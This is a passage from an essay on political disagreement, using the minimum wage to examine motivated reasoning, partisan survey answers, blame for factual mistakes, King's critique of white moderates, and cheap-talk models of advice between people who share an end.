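The increase is large compared with the original gap but small on the five-point scale. It is about what would result if, on each question, one in thirteen left-leaning people and one in eight right-leaning people moved one step towards their own side. But answering six questions is a very mild prompt compared with an election campaign. People at either end of the political spectrum moved most.

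Money had no such effect. Everyone in these groups could split 3 dollars between themselves and a charity working on each topic, and one of the six decisions was carried out. This came as a surprise to most people, but a third group of 377 saw the offer on the same screen as the questions. If people adjust their beliefs to save money, this group should have reported beliefs that made the charities look less deserving, but it did not. A fourth group of 363 knew that another participant would see their answers before deciding what to give, and they did not exaggerate their beliefs to persuade that person. Barron and colleagues suggest that values influence beliefs more than money does, but acknowledge that the stakes were too low to establish this. The owner of a restaurant chain, for example, could gain or lose far more than 3 dollars depending on what people believe about the minimum wage.

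The experiment also doesn't show what changed. Thinking about values may have led people to recall different facts or to want a different answer to be true. Since nobody paid them for accuracy, they may also have changed their answers without changing their beliefs. Barron and colleagues chose factual statements on which scientists have no consensus, because people find it easier to believe what suits them when they don't expect anyone to prove them wrong. Scientists usually have no consensus on the effects of a policy that no government has tried, either.

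Thinking about a social conflict can also increase disagreement. Gennaioli and colleagues asked subjects which group people like them found most threatening, either before or after asking for their views on ten issues. The economic list ran from billionaires who evade taxes to trade union activists, and the cultural list included evangelicals and supporters of Black Lives Matter. Subjects who named a group afterwards began with a question about which animal threatened them, so that everyone had thought about threats before giving their views. Naming a group first widened the gap between people who chose groups on opposite sides by 8 to 35%, but increased the spread of opinion across the whole population by only 2 to 10%.

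Four of the ten questions were about facts, and those answers shifted too. People who had just picked an economic enemy, such as tax-dodging billionaires, moved further apart even on cultural questions such as how often immigrants commit crimes, though picking that enemy gave them no evidence about crime. The effect also appeared among people who supported neither party, so party loyalty cannot be the whole explanation. The effect reversed among people who thought their own group and its enemies disagreed about fewer than three of the ten issues. When they named an enemy first, the gap was about 39% smaller than among comparable people who had not done so. So a campaign can widen or narrow a factual dispute by bringing a particular conflict to mind, with no change in the evidence.

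### Reasoning on behalf of a group

Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto, in *What Is Right Is Right*, describe how a group's moral view can turn into beliefs about facts. People first attach moral significance to an issue, then build justifications that sound factual, and their social circle reinforces the result. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, describes identity-protective cognition, in which people read evidence in ways that keep their beliefs in line with those of their groups. He suspects that people who reason well are more prone to it. Reading evidence this way makes a kind of sense, because one voter's opinion of gun control has almost no effect on gun policy, but he may lose friends if his opinion differs from theirs.

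Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, gave people a table of results that is easy to misread. For example, such a table might show that 200 people who used a new skin cream got better and 100 got worse, while 80 people who did not use it got better and 20 got worse. Only two thirds of the users improved, compared with four fifths of the others, but the cream can seem to work because 200 is the largest number in the table. People who were good with numbers were more likely to answer correctly about the skin cream. When the same figures described a gun ban's effect on crime, liberals and conservatives gave different answers, and the gap was widest among the people who were best with numbers. If political disagreements over evidence came from poor understanding, the gap should have been narrowest among those people.

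Other researchers have had trouble finding this effect of numerical skill. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, found that people read political data in a biased way, but did not find that more numerate people were more biased. A 2017 guest post on the blog of Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project disputed that their test was convincing. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues ran a modified version in Western Europe with questions about immigration and did not find the effect. Neither did *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), which followed a plan fixed in advance. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024) lists these two studies, along with a 2023 study that tried to meet the objections to earlier replications and also did not find the effect.

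The same article questions whether the mechanism Kahan describes is motivated at all, even by his own definition. People may check a surprising result more carefully than an expected one simply because a surprising result is more likely to be a mistake. Someone good with numbers who does this will catch more errors in data that contradict her beliefs, and will look biased without having wanted any particular answer. So the evidence that people read data in favour of their own side is much better than the evidence that clever people do it most.

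Aaron Ancell's "tribal rationalizers" view, which Hannon sets out, goes further than Kahan's account. On this view, most people inherit a party, adopt whatever opinions help them fit in, and then interpret both facts and values to suit, often repeating reasons the party has supplied. They therefore settle on a policy first and make predictions to fit it, the reverse of Friedman's picture. This would explain why 69% of Democrats but only 23% of Republicans say that human activity causes climate change, which almost all scientists accept. In *The Fact of Unreasonable Pluralism* (2019), Ancell argues that any liberal society will contain many people whose political views are unreasonable in this way.

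An experiment by Geoffrey Cohen, described in Hannon's *Disagreement or Badmouthing?*, supports the view that beliefs about means can follow from party loyalty. Cohen told people about two welfare programmes, one extremely generous and the other extremely harsh. Democrats and Republicans alike approved of whichever one he said their party supported, and both insisted that they had judged it on its merits. If this view is right, and the two parties' leaders swapped positions on the minimum wage, most of their supporters would swap forecasts about job losses.

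Party loyalty explains some people's policy views better than others'. Hannon allows that people who devote their careers to politics have real beliefs about policy, and that a voter may inherit a party and later come to believe what it stands for. Among the economists whom Fuchs and colleagues surveyed, party added little to the explanation of policy views once the researchers had accounted for values.

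### Partisans who don't mean what they say

All this assumes that people believe what they tell researchers. Just after Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017, researchers showed Americans photographs of the crowds at his inauguration and Barack Obama's, without identifying them, and asked which had more people. Obama's crowd was far larger. Bullock and Lenz (2019), in *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, report that 15% of Trump voters chose the wrong photograph, compared with 2% of Hillary Clinton's. As Hannon notes, the share was highest among Trump supporters with college degrees, at 26%. People could answer the question just by looking at the photographs, so those who got it wrong probably knew the right answer and gave the other one to support their side, which political scientists call cheerleading.

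Small payments for correct answers reduce the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to factual questions. In the experiments that Bullock and Lenz review, the gap averaged 12 to 15 points out of 100 on questions such as the unemployment rate, and paying people two dollars or less for a correct answer cut it by half or more. In one experiment people could also earn a smaller sum by admitting that they did not know. They chose "don't know" 46% of the time, compared with 15% when it paid nothing. At the highest rates, one dollar for a correct answer and 33 cents for "don't know", the gap vanished.

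Bullock and Lenz point out that paying people for correct answers may also make them think harder, so the answers that change with payment were not necessarily all insincere cheering for a party. Someone who doesn't know what happened to inflation under a president from the other party may remember only the bad news about him, or guess that her own party generally manages the economy better. Her answer is sincere but careless, and payment would improve it too. Researchers have few ways to tell such answers from cheering.

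Some partisan beliefs also seem sincere. In one survey 44% of Republicans said Obama was a Muslim, and 42% still said so when denying it would have let them finish five minutes early. People act on some of these beliefs, too. Republicans enrolled in health insurance under Obama's Affordable Care Act at lower rates, and parents seem to vaccinate their children more when their party holds the presidency. Mutual fund managers invest more in companies run by people from their party, although this lowers their returns.

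The payment experiments also asked about facts that were already on record. Disputes about means are mostly about forecasts, and researchers can't pay for a correct forecast of job losses on the day of the survey because nobody yet knows which forecast is correct. So nobody knows how much cheering widens the gap between the optimist's 3% and the pessimist's 15%. It may widen gaps over forecasts more than gaps over recorded facts, because people face no penalty for a wrong forecast until the results come in.

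Hannon concludes that many political disagreements are not genuine. He argues that Americans have come to dislike their opponents much more, while their positions on most issues have hardly moved apart. Survey answers often express support for a party, and many voters have no stable beliefs about policy. He compares them to basketball fans, who support a team because they come from its city, not because they have studied its tactics. This would explain why evidence rarely ends an argument, and why more than a quarter of liberals in one survey agreed both that Obama's policies had already created a strong recovery and that Republican laws had made one impossible. Hannon adds that agreement may not be genuine either, since two people who both say they favour regulation may only be expressing support for the same party.

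Hannon's conclusion is plausible if it covers only beliefs. In Stevenson's terms, two people who cheer for opposite sides still disagree in attitude, and one of their sides will set the minimum wage. Hannon's argument therefore counts against Friedman's view. If the parties privately agree about the facts more than they admit, and still want different policies, different predictions cannot explain their disagreement.

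### When values and allies may guide belief

Loyalty and values can be reasonable guides to beliefs about means. A voter with a job and a family may not have time to read the research on minimum wages, so she relies on people who want what she wants. If her party shares her ends and employs economists, its support for raising the minimum wage is some evidence that the increase will work, much as Ann's vote was evidence for Bob. Two voters who trust different sources may then diverge in their beliefs without either making a mistake, as the optimist and the pessimist did over the same study.

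This defence seems to fit the people in Cohen's experiment poorly. They could have taken the party's support as a sign that a programme served their ends, but Hannon reports that Gabriel Lenz tested whether voters use their party in this way and found little support for the idea. Cohen's subjects also denied that the party had influenced them, whereas people who rely on an adviser usually know that they do. And a belief taken from a party is only as well supported as the party's reasons for it. If party leaders opposed the wage rise just to embarrass the government, a million followers repeating the forecast of 15% would add nothing to the evidence for it.

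Values can properly affect how sure someone needs to be before acting. Someone who weighs every dollar equally needs, as before, a 49% chance that losses will be 3% rather than 15%. Someone who gives double weight to the dollars that displaced workers lose should require a chance above about 85%. If both estimate the chance at 70%, they will vote differently without either distorting the facts. The second person goes wrong only if her concern for displaced workers leads her to estimate 30% when the evidence supports 70%.

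Many people would forgive someone who let her concern for workers distort her estimate of a policy's effects. Cusimano and Lombrozo, in *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief*, found that people treat moral considerations as legitimate grounds for believing things the evidence does not support, such as that a friend is innocent of a crime. Loyalty may be a good reason to think well of a friend, but it is a poor reason to adopt a forecast, because forecasts guide decisions that affect other people. Her distorted estimate makes her more likely to choose a policy that harms the workers she cares about.

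### Telling a dispute about means from a stand-in

The most useful sign is whether a person's position changes when she gives up the belief she offered as her reason for it. If the pessimist accepts a forecast of 3% but then says the real trouble is higher prices, and when that objection fails says it is the fate of small shops, her opposition probably rests on something other than the forecast. Some people do have several reasons, but losing each one should leave them a little less opposed. An interviewer can ask people in advance how their position would change if they gave up the belief, though a partisan can answer that question out of party loyalty too.

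A belief is also suspect when it changes in response to things that are not evidence for or against it. Someone whose wage forecast changes the week her party changes its policy, or whose trust in vaccines depends on who is president, is not reporting what she has learned about wages or vaccines.

A third sign is that all her beliefs favour the same side. Most policies have both costs and benefits, so a person who sees no benefit in a policy she finds immoral, or no cost in one she admires, has probably based her forecast on her moral judgement. Similarly, the effect of a wage rise on jobs has no obvious connection with how often immigrants commit crimes, so a voter whose answers to twenty such questions all favour one party has probably taken them from the party. This is weaker evidence when a general theory connects the questions. An economist who thinks employers respond strongly to costs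 will expect bad results from minimum wages, payroll taxes and strict hiring rules, and may have good reasons for the theory.

How people act when accuracy matters to them is also evidence of what they believe. An employer who publicly predicts that the rise will destroy jobs, but budgets to keep every worker next year, does not believe his prediction, at least about his own firm.

The signs that a belief follows from values or party loyalty may appear on only one side. The optimist may have a real forecast while his opponent's stands in for her values or loyalty, in which case new evidence could change his forecast but not hers. The signs also concern how someone came to hold a belief, and a belief that a voter took from her party can still be true. Undecided voters need to know how many jobs the rise would eliminate, however the two arrived at their figures.

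## Blame and respect between people who share an end

Suppose the government raises the wage on the optimist's advice and 15% of the workers lose their jobs. The pessimist, who warned against it, may think the optimist deserves blame as well as correction. The optimist may answer that they both wanted the workers to earn more, and that he only got a forecast wrong.

Alam and Gill (2026), in *Partisan Animosity as Blame*, describe blame as a hostile attitude, ranging from irritation to hatred, towards people one sees as thinking or acting immorally. They argue that much of the hostility between political parties is blame, and that people direct it mainly at what their opponents believe and want, because they rarely see them act. If so, learning that an opponent wants the same outcome should remove one of the main grounds for hostility.

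### An argument against condemning the other side

The optimist's answer relies on an argument that people often leave unstated:

1. The opponent wants the same outcome as her critic.
2. So if she supports the worse policy, she is mistaken about what it will do.
3. Nobody is to blame for acting on a factual mistake made in good faith.
4. So her critic should not condemn her.

An example from Alam and Gill shows why people find this persuasive. A man who interrupts a woman seems to think that she doesn't deserve respect. If we learn that he is deaf in one ear and didn't hear her speaking, we blame him less, although he did the same thing. Similarly, a vote that puts 150 people out of work may look callous until we learn that the voter expected 30 to lose their jobs.

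People who share an end can favour different policies without anyone being mistaken, because they may give the end different weights, accept different moral constraints or differ in their attitude to risk. When someone is mistaken, it may be the person criticising the other's choice.

The critic also has to judge whether the opponent shares the end, and the clearer the evidence about means, the less likely that is. Suppose 90% of citizens care about low-paid workers, and the other 10% don't and all oppose the wage rise. If the evidence is so mixed that 40% of the caring citizens oppose it too, then 36 of every 46 opponents care about the workers, or 78%. If the evidence favors the rise so clearly that only 2% of the caring citizens oppose it, about 15% of opponents care. Someone who thinks the evidence is clearer than it is will therefore judge opponents' motives too harshly.

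### Whether ignorance is an excuse

The philosophers Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen argue that ignorance excuses far more than people suppose. Take a minister who votes for the wage rise without knowing that it will cost 15% of the workers their jobs. On their view, she is to blame for the vote only if she is to blame for her ignorance, and she is to blame for that only if it came from something she did wrong earlier, such as throwing away a report. She is to blame for throwing away the report, in turn, only if she knew at the time that it was wrong or was to blame for not knowing. So she is to blame for the vote only if her ignorance traces back to something she did knowing it was wrong. Rosen adds that we can seldom be sure anyone has knowingly done wrong, because people usually talk themselves into thinking that what they are doing is all right.

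If this argument is right, the optimist isn't to blame, but neither is almost anybody else. Zimmerman and Rosen apply it to ignorance about morality as well as ignorance about facts. Rosen's example is a slaveholder in an ancient society where nobody questioned slavery. If the slaveholder has an excuse, so does a voter who sincerely believes that poor people's earnings don't matter. Whether people share an end would then make no difference to blame.

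Elizabeth Harman, by contrast, holds that moral ignorance need not excuse people. In her view, we blame people for caring too little about what matters, and a false moral belief can itself be a way of caring too little. Someone who unknowingly hands a guest a poisoned drink need not lack concern for him, but someone who knows about the poison and thinks poisoning guests is fine does. One may object that the slaveholder could hardly have believed that slavery was wrong. Harman holds that people can be to blame for such a belief even if they were no more careless in forming it than their neighbours were.

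The argument against condemning people who share one's end depends on something like Harman's distinction between factual and moral mistakes, because otherwise the shared end would make no difference to it. But if blame is a response to too little concern, as she holds, a factual mistake excuses someone only when it doesn't come from that lack of concern.

### How much people should find out first

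When a factual mistake shows a lack of concern, the most common reason is carelessness. Imagine a minister who thinks a wage rise is equally likely to cause job losses of 3% or 15%. The rise would increase the workers' total earnings by 670 dollars an hour if losses are small and reduce them by 650 dollars if losses are large, for an average gain of 10 dollars. She could find out which forecast is right by reading a report on her desk. She would then support the rise only when it would help, and the average gain would be 335 dollars. Leaving the report unread therefore costs the workers an average of 325 dollars an hour, or 650,000 dollars a year if they each work 2,000 hours. If she votes for the rise without reading the report, she cannot excuse her vote by saying that she made an honest mistake about jobs.

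A voter whose ballot has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the matter would gain the workers an average of 65 cents a year by reading the same report. Real reports are less conclusive, so both figures should be lower, but the minister's would still be a million times the voter's. Most voters have a good excuse for not knowing much about the minimum wage, while ministers, campaigners and newspaper editors have a much weaker one.

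The minister's carelessness is worse because she shares the end. By campaigning on behalf of low-paid workers, she accepted that their earnings matter and gave them a reason to trust her. If she had said openly that they were no concern of hers, they could have criticised her values, but they would not have relied on her.

Some people stay ignorant on purpose. If the minister leaves the report unopened because she suspects it will give her reason to change her vote, even Zimmerman and Rosen can blame her, provided she knows she ought to read it. A motivated belief that someone has acquired without noticing is harder to judge. On Zimmerman and Rosen's view the person has an excuse, but on Harman's view that depends on what shaped the belief, and someone who lets party loyalty outweigh the workers' interests may be showing too little concern for them.

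The 150 people who lost their jobs may accept that the minister meant well and still want their jobs back. An excuse affects what others may think of her, but it does not cancel her duty to repair the harm or anyone else's right to vote her out. It also stops applying once the pessimist has shown her the payroll records, because she can no longer say she didn't know.

### King and the white moderates

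In April 1963 Martin Luther King was in jail in Birmingham, Alabama, after leading demonstrations against segregation. Eight white clergymen had published a statement calling the demonstrations "unwise and untimely". *Letter from Birmingham Jail* (King 1963) addresses them as men of "genuine good will" who had sincerely set out their criticisms. King thus conceded much of what the argument against condemnation requires, but still blamed people like them severely.

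One of King's complaints was about the facts. The clergymen thought negotiation would do better than demonstrations. King replied that a nonviolent campaign begins by collecting facts, then tries negotiation, and turns to direct action only after campaigners have prepared themselves to accept blows and jail. The Birmingham campaigners had already negotiated, and merchants had promised to take down humiliating racial signs in their shops, but the signs were still there months later. So far this is an ordinary disagreement about means, in which King had the better evidence.

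Another complaint is about who would suffer from a mistake. King wrote that it was perhaps easy for people who had never felt "the stinging darts of segregation" to say "wait". He described lynchings, police killings and having to explain to his six-year-old daughter why she was not allowed into an amusement park. If the clergymen were wrong about how long justice would take, other people would suffer for it.

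King confessed that he had almost concluded that the "great stumbling block" to Black Americans' freedom was not the Ku Klux Klan but the white moderate, who says he agrees with the goal but cannot accept the methods. King charged the moderate with caring more about order than justice, and with thinking he could set the timetable for another man's freedom. He found shallow understanding from well-meaning people more frustrating than complete misunderstanding from hostile people.

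If the moderate cares more about order, he and King share values but weigh them differently. The charge about the timetable is different, because it would hold even if the moderate weighed those values as King does and were right about the facts. Suppose a year's patience would have ended segregation sooner. King could still say that the people who had to live under segregation for that year should decide whether to wait. The argument against condemnation leaves out this complaint, because it assumes that an opponent can be wrong only about what a policy will do.

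A shared end also gives the moderate's opposition more influence. Suppose a bystander thinks the demonstrations have an even chance of working. A Klansman would condemn them either way, so the bystander learns nothing from his condemnation. The moderate, a known supporter of desegregation, would presumably be more likely to condemn them if they were going to fail. If he had an 80% chance of condemning demonstrations that would fail and a 20% chance of condemning ones that would work, his condemnation would lower the bystander's estimate from 50% to 20%. When the moderate is wrong, he does more damage than the Klansman, and people who depend on the campaign have reason to be angrier with him if he spoke carelessly.

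The clergymen had a case too. The Gospel Coalition's *An Annotated Guide to Martin Luther King's Letter from Birmingham Jail*, citing a book by the historian S. Jonathan Bass, reports that some of them had worked for racial justice and were hurt by the public criticism. The criticism followed them for the rest of their lives. King was describing moderates as a type, and his description probably fitted some of the eight much better than others.

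Friction between groups with similar aims is common. Freud wrote of the "narcissism of minor differences". The psychologists Judith White and Ellen Langer use the term "horizontal hostility" for cases where members of a distinctive minority look down on a similar but more conventional group, as some vegans look down on vegetarians. To the minority, the more conventional group may seem to be telling the public that a smaller change is enough. Animal-rights abolitionists make the same criticism of campaigners for bigger cages.

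Similarity alone probably does not produce hatred. *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups* (Weisel and Böhm, 2015) reports experiments that matched football fans with fans of their own club, of a club with no special rivalry, or of a historic rival, and then did the same with supporters of political parties. Participants could keep their money, use it to help their own group, or use it to hurt the other. The importance of hatred depended on the level of enmity between the groups and on whether the conflict was a moral one. This may explain why quarrels between allies become so bitter once one side decides that the other's method is immoral.

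### Politics as error and politics as conflict

King treated the moderates as people he could persuade, and he also put pressure on them. Political writers often recommend only one of these approaches. Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex essay *Conflict Vs. Mistake* contrasts the two attitudes. Mistake theorists see politics as medicine, with everyone a doctor arguing over the diagnosis of a sick state. Conflict theorists see it as war between groups with different interests. LessWrong's *Conflict vs Mistake* traces the distinction to a Reddit user and describes it as the difference between failing at shared goals and having incompatible ones.

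Mistake theorists value open debate, research and intelligence, and are suspicious of passion because people can be just as passionate when they are wrong. Conflict theorists think debate has a small role at best, as it does when a worker asks the boss for a raise. They value unity and passion, and suspect that complicated arguments against helping the poor are excuses.

Each attitude also comes in an easy and a hard version. Easy mistake theorists think their opponents are stupid, while hard ones think the questions are difficult, as in Alexander's example of the minimum wage. Easy conflict theorists think their opponents are villains, while hard ones see a clash between different but understandable worldviews. A person can therefore respect or despise opponents under either attitude, so calling a dispute a mistake is not always kinder than calling it a conflict.

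Mistake theory fails when the other side knows the facts. The owner of a restaurant chain might privately expect the wage rise to cut 3% of jobs, but tell the newspapers 15% because the rise would reduce his profits. If a mistake theorist sends him better studies, he will find fault with each one, and his workers will still earn 10 dollars an hour. In *Highlights From The Comments On Conflict Vs. Mistake*, Alexander (2018) quotes critics who made this point about his own example of why debate matters, a hospital owned by a drug company that sacks doctors for prescribing its competitors' products. The hospital's patients have good reason to suspect a conflict of interest.

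Conflict theory fails when the other side is sincere, and it can fail even against dishonest opponents. In Alexander's parody, the elite pays an expert to warn that taxing the rich would make a volcano erupt. One reader replied that the volcano might erupt anyway, because bad motives don't make a claim false. If people ignore the 15% forecast because restaurant owners like it, and it is right, 150 workers will lose their jobs. Another critic pointed out that people who believe a dishonest expert are mistaken, so a campaigner who sees politics as war still needs to prove the expert wrong.

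Both attitudes tend to confirm themselves. If everyone treats an honest pessimist as the restaurant owners' agent, he may stop explaining his reasons, which will make him look like one. The owner always has another argument, so a person determined to see him as mistaken never has to conclude otherwise. One of Alexander's commenters compared this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone does best if all sides discuss policy honestly, but a faction that refuses to compromise gains more than it should until every side does the same.

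A reader argued in the comments that even selfish opponents make mistakes, because a quiet settlement is usually better for both than a fight. A company and a union with opposed interests may both lose from a strike. Likewise, people who share an end can have a real conflict over who will pay for it or lead the campaign. Alexander agreed that both attitudes look ridiculous at the extremes and that everybody combines them in some proportion. In the original essay, he had written that he thought mistake theory was probably more helpful in general, though he was less sure of this than before.

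### What people think drives their opponents

People seem to see their opponents as more hostile than those opponents say they are. In *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014) asked 285 American Democrats and Republicans why one of the two parties engages in conflict. Those who rated their own party gave love for its own side an average of 4.47 as a motive and hatred of the other side 3.63. Those who rated the opposing party gave hatred 4.56 and love 3.53. This reversal accounted for 23% of the variation in ratings left after allowing for other effects, which psychologists consider large.

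The researchers found the same pattern when they asked 497 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians why many people on each side supported violence.

| Who answered | Own side: love / hate | Other side: love / hate |
|---|---|---|
| Israelis | 3.10 / 2.30 | 2.23 / 3.27 |
| Palestinians | 3.34 / 3.29 | 2.77 / 3.45 |

Palestinians rated their own side's hatred almost as high as its love. The researchers think this may reflect the Palestinians' weaker position, since an oppressed group may find it more acceptable to express anger. In a further sample of 498 Israelis, those who saw Palestinians as more driven by hatred were less willing to negotiate (a correlation of −0.23) and more inclined to think that Palestinians are bad by nature (0.27). These correlations are modest, accounting for about 5% and 7% of the variation.

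Hughes and Stewart (2025), in *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, repeated the American study with 635 people and then with 641, and found a slightly larger effect both times. The effect was still present when 500 of the second group answered again three months later. People who felt more threatened by the other party rated its motives worse, but did not rate their own party's motives any better. The researchers measured the sense of threat but did not vary it, so they cannot say whether feeling threatened makes people think worse of their opponents or results from it.

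These studies do not show whose account of the motives is right. Each side may describe its own motives too favorably, so its opponents' harsher account could be closer to the truth. Waytz and colleagues use "bias" to mean a tendency, not an error. The questions also don't cover whether the two sides share an end. An opponent who acts out of love for his own party doesn't want to hurt anyone, but he may still want something quite different from what his critics want.

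In their last study, Waytz and colleagues offered money to some of 331 Democrats and Republicans for judging the other party accurately. People who weren't offered money rated the other party's hatred at 5.27 and its love at 3.89, while those who were offered it rated hatred at 4.35 and love at 4.70. Those offered money were also more hopeful about resolving the conflict, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. As with the partisan answers to factual questions that Bullock and Lenz reviewed, the money may have made people think harder or only made them stop cheering for their side. Either way, many of them could describe their opponents more kindly when they had a reason to.

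### What happens when people learn that they share values

If blame depends on what people think their opponents value, disagreement over values should drive people apart. Jung and Clifford (2025), in *Varieties of Values*, tested this with 863 Americans from a nationally representative panel. Each participant rated six of 102 statements covering 21 values, and said how far each answer reflected "fundamental beliefs about right and wrong". Participants rated care and fairness as the most moral values, and power as the least.

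Participants then read about six invented people, with details such as age, job, religion and party. Each person was randomly assigned to agree or disagree with one of the statements the participant had rated. Participants said how they felt about each person, how happy they would be to have them as a neighbour, and how comfortable they would be letting them look after the house. On a combined scale from 0 to 1, disagreement over a value lowered the score by 0.11, more than half a standard deviation. Belonging to the other party rather than the participant's own lowered it by 0.09.

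The effect was much larger for values that participants saw as moral. For the question about the house, it grew from 0.03 among people who saw no moral issue in the value to 0.13 among those who saw a very strong one, and for the question about neighbours, from 0.05 to 0.15. Across the 21 values, disagreement divided people more over values that participants rated as more moral on average. The correlation between a value's moral rating and its effect on the score was −0.82.

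This suggests that people will trust an opponent more if they learn that she shares their moral values. But the invented people took a position only on a value, so nobody read about someone who shares the value but rejects the policy that seems to follow from it. King's moderate is such a person, and his case suggests that sharing a value may sometimes make things worse. Some of the statements also mixed values with policies, such as one saying it is morally wrong for rich children to inherit a lot of money while poor children inherit nothing.

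Belot and Briscese (2022), in *Reducing Polarization on Abortion, Guns and Immigration*, studied something closer to real disagreement. In April 2022 they offered 2,507 Americans the chance to hear short recordings of people who disagreed with them about abortion, guns and immigration. Before listening, 838 participants learned that the speakers shared their support for five human rights, such as freedom from slavery. Another 827 learned that the speakers shared their support for five rules of etiquette, such as saying "please". The other 842 learned nothing about the speakers.

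About 69% of participants listened to all three recordings, and learning about common ground did not affect how much people listened. About 10% said that a recording had changed their view. Learning about common ground did not change the average view on any topic, but it made views on some topics less extreme. Both messages had this effect on abortion, only the etiquette message had it on immigration, and neither affected views on guns. The changes must have been small, because across all participants the average distance from the middle of the 0-to-10 scale was the same before and after, to one decimal place, on every topic.

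The message about etiquette worked at least as well as the one about human rights, although views on saying "please" have no bearing on abortion, so the softening probably came from a general sense of similarity rather than from discovering a shared end behind the dispute. The rights message was also unlikely to reveal a shared end. One of its five rights was that everyone has a right to life, liberty and security of person, which both sides of the abortion debate accept because they disagree about who counts as "everyone". Belot and Briscese also measured what people thought of the policies, not of each other. The experiments that Noray and colleagues have registered should provide more evidence about warmth between opponents.

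Other ways of reducing hostility have produced short-lived gains. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, 2025) combined results for 77 treatments from 25 published studies. The average treatment improved feelings towards the other party by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, and the gain disappeared within two weeks. *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization* (2022) reports that a conversation with someone from the other party about their perfect day greatly reduced hostility, but the effect faded within three months. Those conversations involved neither a shared end nor an argument about policy.

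Changing how people explain their opponents' beliefs may affect blame more directly. Alam and Gill (2024), in *Partisan animosity through the lens of blame*, told participants how one political opponent's views had formed, and that experiences shape everyone's politics and could change it again. The message reduced cold feelings among both Democrats and Republicans. In later experiments it made Democrats more compassionate, and made Republicans less angry and contemptuous but no more compassionate. The message is close to Rosen's thought about the slaveholder, and it worked without claiming that the two sides want the same thing.

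### When appeals to common ground silence people

Calls for civility and reminders of shared goals are less neutral than they sound, because the cost of waiting falls unevenly. If the optimist and the pessimist discuss the wage rise calmly for another year and the optimist is right about jobs, the delay costs the workers 1.34 million dollars in earnings, at 2,000 hours each, while the two people talking lose nothing. If the pessimist is right, the delay saves the workers 1.3 million dollars. Either way, someone who asks for more time is choosing an outcome for the workers, who can reasonably object to an appeal to good will that ignores this.

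Civility can also be easier for people with less at stake. Someone whose rent depends on the vote will find it harder to stay calm than someone who studies wages, so an audience that judges speakers by their calm will give the scholar an advantage whether or not the scholar is right. People who treat anger as a sign of bad faith may miss evidence that only the angry person has, such as what it is like to be sacked. Hostility also has a use. Alam and Gill note that people blame others partly to protect a community they think is good. The conversations about a perfect day reduced hostility but did not evidently improve a broad range of attitudes relevant to holding politicians to account.

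Manuel Knoll (2020), in *Deep Disagreements on Values, Justice, and Moral Issues*, asks people not to call opponents ignorant, irrational, insincere or malicious "without evidence or good reasons", and to treat their positions as worthy of respect even when they think them wrong. The qualification leaves room for justified blame such as King's, since he had evidence for his charges. But Knoll is writing about good-faith disputes that argument cannot resolve. When records can show that a forecast was wrong, the forecast no longer deserves respect, though the person who made it may.

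King's letter suggests a distinction between asking for courtesy and asking for quiet. He promised to answer his critics in "patient and reasonable terms", and he did, while refusing to call off the demonstrations. He distinguished a negative peace, in which there is no tension, from a positive peace, in which there is justice. A moderate who asked only for courtesy would have had little to complain about. One who asked for quiet was asking Black residents to endure segregation for longer because he predicted that talks would work. He could have shown that he took the shared goal seriously by accepting some hardship himself, for instance by refusing to shop in segregated stores until the talks succeeded.

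## How to conduct a debate about means

Courtesy makes a debate easier to bear, but to settle which policy works, people have to learn from each other. A shared end ought to help, because people who want the same outcome have much less reason to mislead each other, though they may still have some. A union, by contrast, gains if the company overestimates the union's readiness to strike. The company knows this, so it discounts what the union says.

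### How much a speaker can credibly say

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much information can pass between two people whose aims differ. In the best-known version of the model, a speaker knows a number between 0 and 1, while the listener knows only that every value is equally likely. The speaker can send any message without penalty, and the listener cannot check it. The listener then chooses an action. The listener wants the action to equal the number, and the speaker wants it to be higher by an amount b. Each person's loss is the square of the distance between the action taken and the action they wanted.

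If the listener took messages at face value, the speaker would always overstate the number. The listener would expect this and mark the message down, the speaker would overstate further, and exact figures would soon mean nothing. But vaguer messages can survive. Crawford and Sobel show that the speaker in effect reports only which of several ranges the number lies in. At the border between two ranges the speaker must be indifferent between the two messages, which makes each range wider than the one below it by 4b. N ranges therefore need more than 2N(N−1)b of the available length of 1, so the largest possible number of messages is the largest whole number N for which

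2N(N−1)b < 1

If b is 1/20, three ranges need more than 0.6 and four would need more than 1.2, so three messages are credible. If b is 1/4, even two ranges would need more than the whole length, so nothing the speaker says is informative. If b is 0, there is no limit on the number of ranges, and the speaker can tell the truth.

Suppose a minister must choose a wage rise of between nothing and 2 dollars an hour. His adviser knows which rise he would choose if he had her information, but she would like it to be 10 cents higher, perhaps because she worries a little less about displaced workers. Her bias, b, is therefore 1/20 of the range. The most she can credibly tell him is whether the right rise is below 27 cents, between 27 and 93 cents, or above 93 cents. The top range is the widest because he knows she favours higher wages, so he has least reason to believe her when she recommends a large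 rise. If she wanted 50 cents more than he did, he would learn nothing from her.

This hurts the adviser too. If she could commit to telling the truth, the rise would always be 10 cents below the one she wants. With only three messages, the rise typically misses her figure by about 27 cents (root mean square). Both would therefore gain from a rule that kept her honest, provided they agreed on it before she knew the answer.

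When b is 0, honesty is possible but not guaranteed. If the minister ignores all advice, his adviser has no reason to choose her words carefully, which in turn gives him no reason to start listening. The minister must also know that b is 0, much as Bob could learn from Ann's vote only because he knew what she wanted.

### Hiding evidence from someone who wants the same thing

*Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) models an adviser who can work to obtain evidence and then either show it or say nothing. It shows that a difference in priors is enough to make the adviser withhold evidence, even if the adviser and the decision maker have the same preferences.

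The wage rise shows why. Suppose the minister thinks there is a 60% chance that job losses will be small (3%) rather than large (15%), while the optimist advising him thinks the chance is 80%. Both judge the rise by the workers' total earnings, so both want it if that chance is above about 49%. The minister thinks there is a 50% chance that the optimist has a study, and any study correctly indicates whether losses will be small or large 75% of the time.

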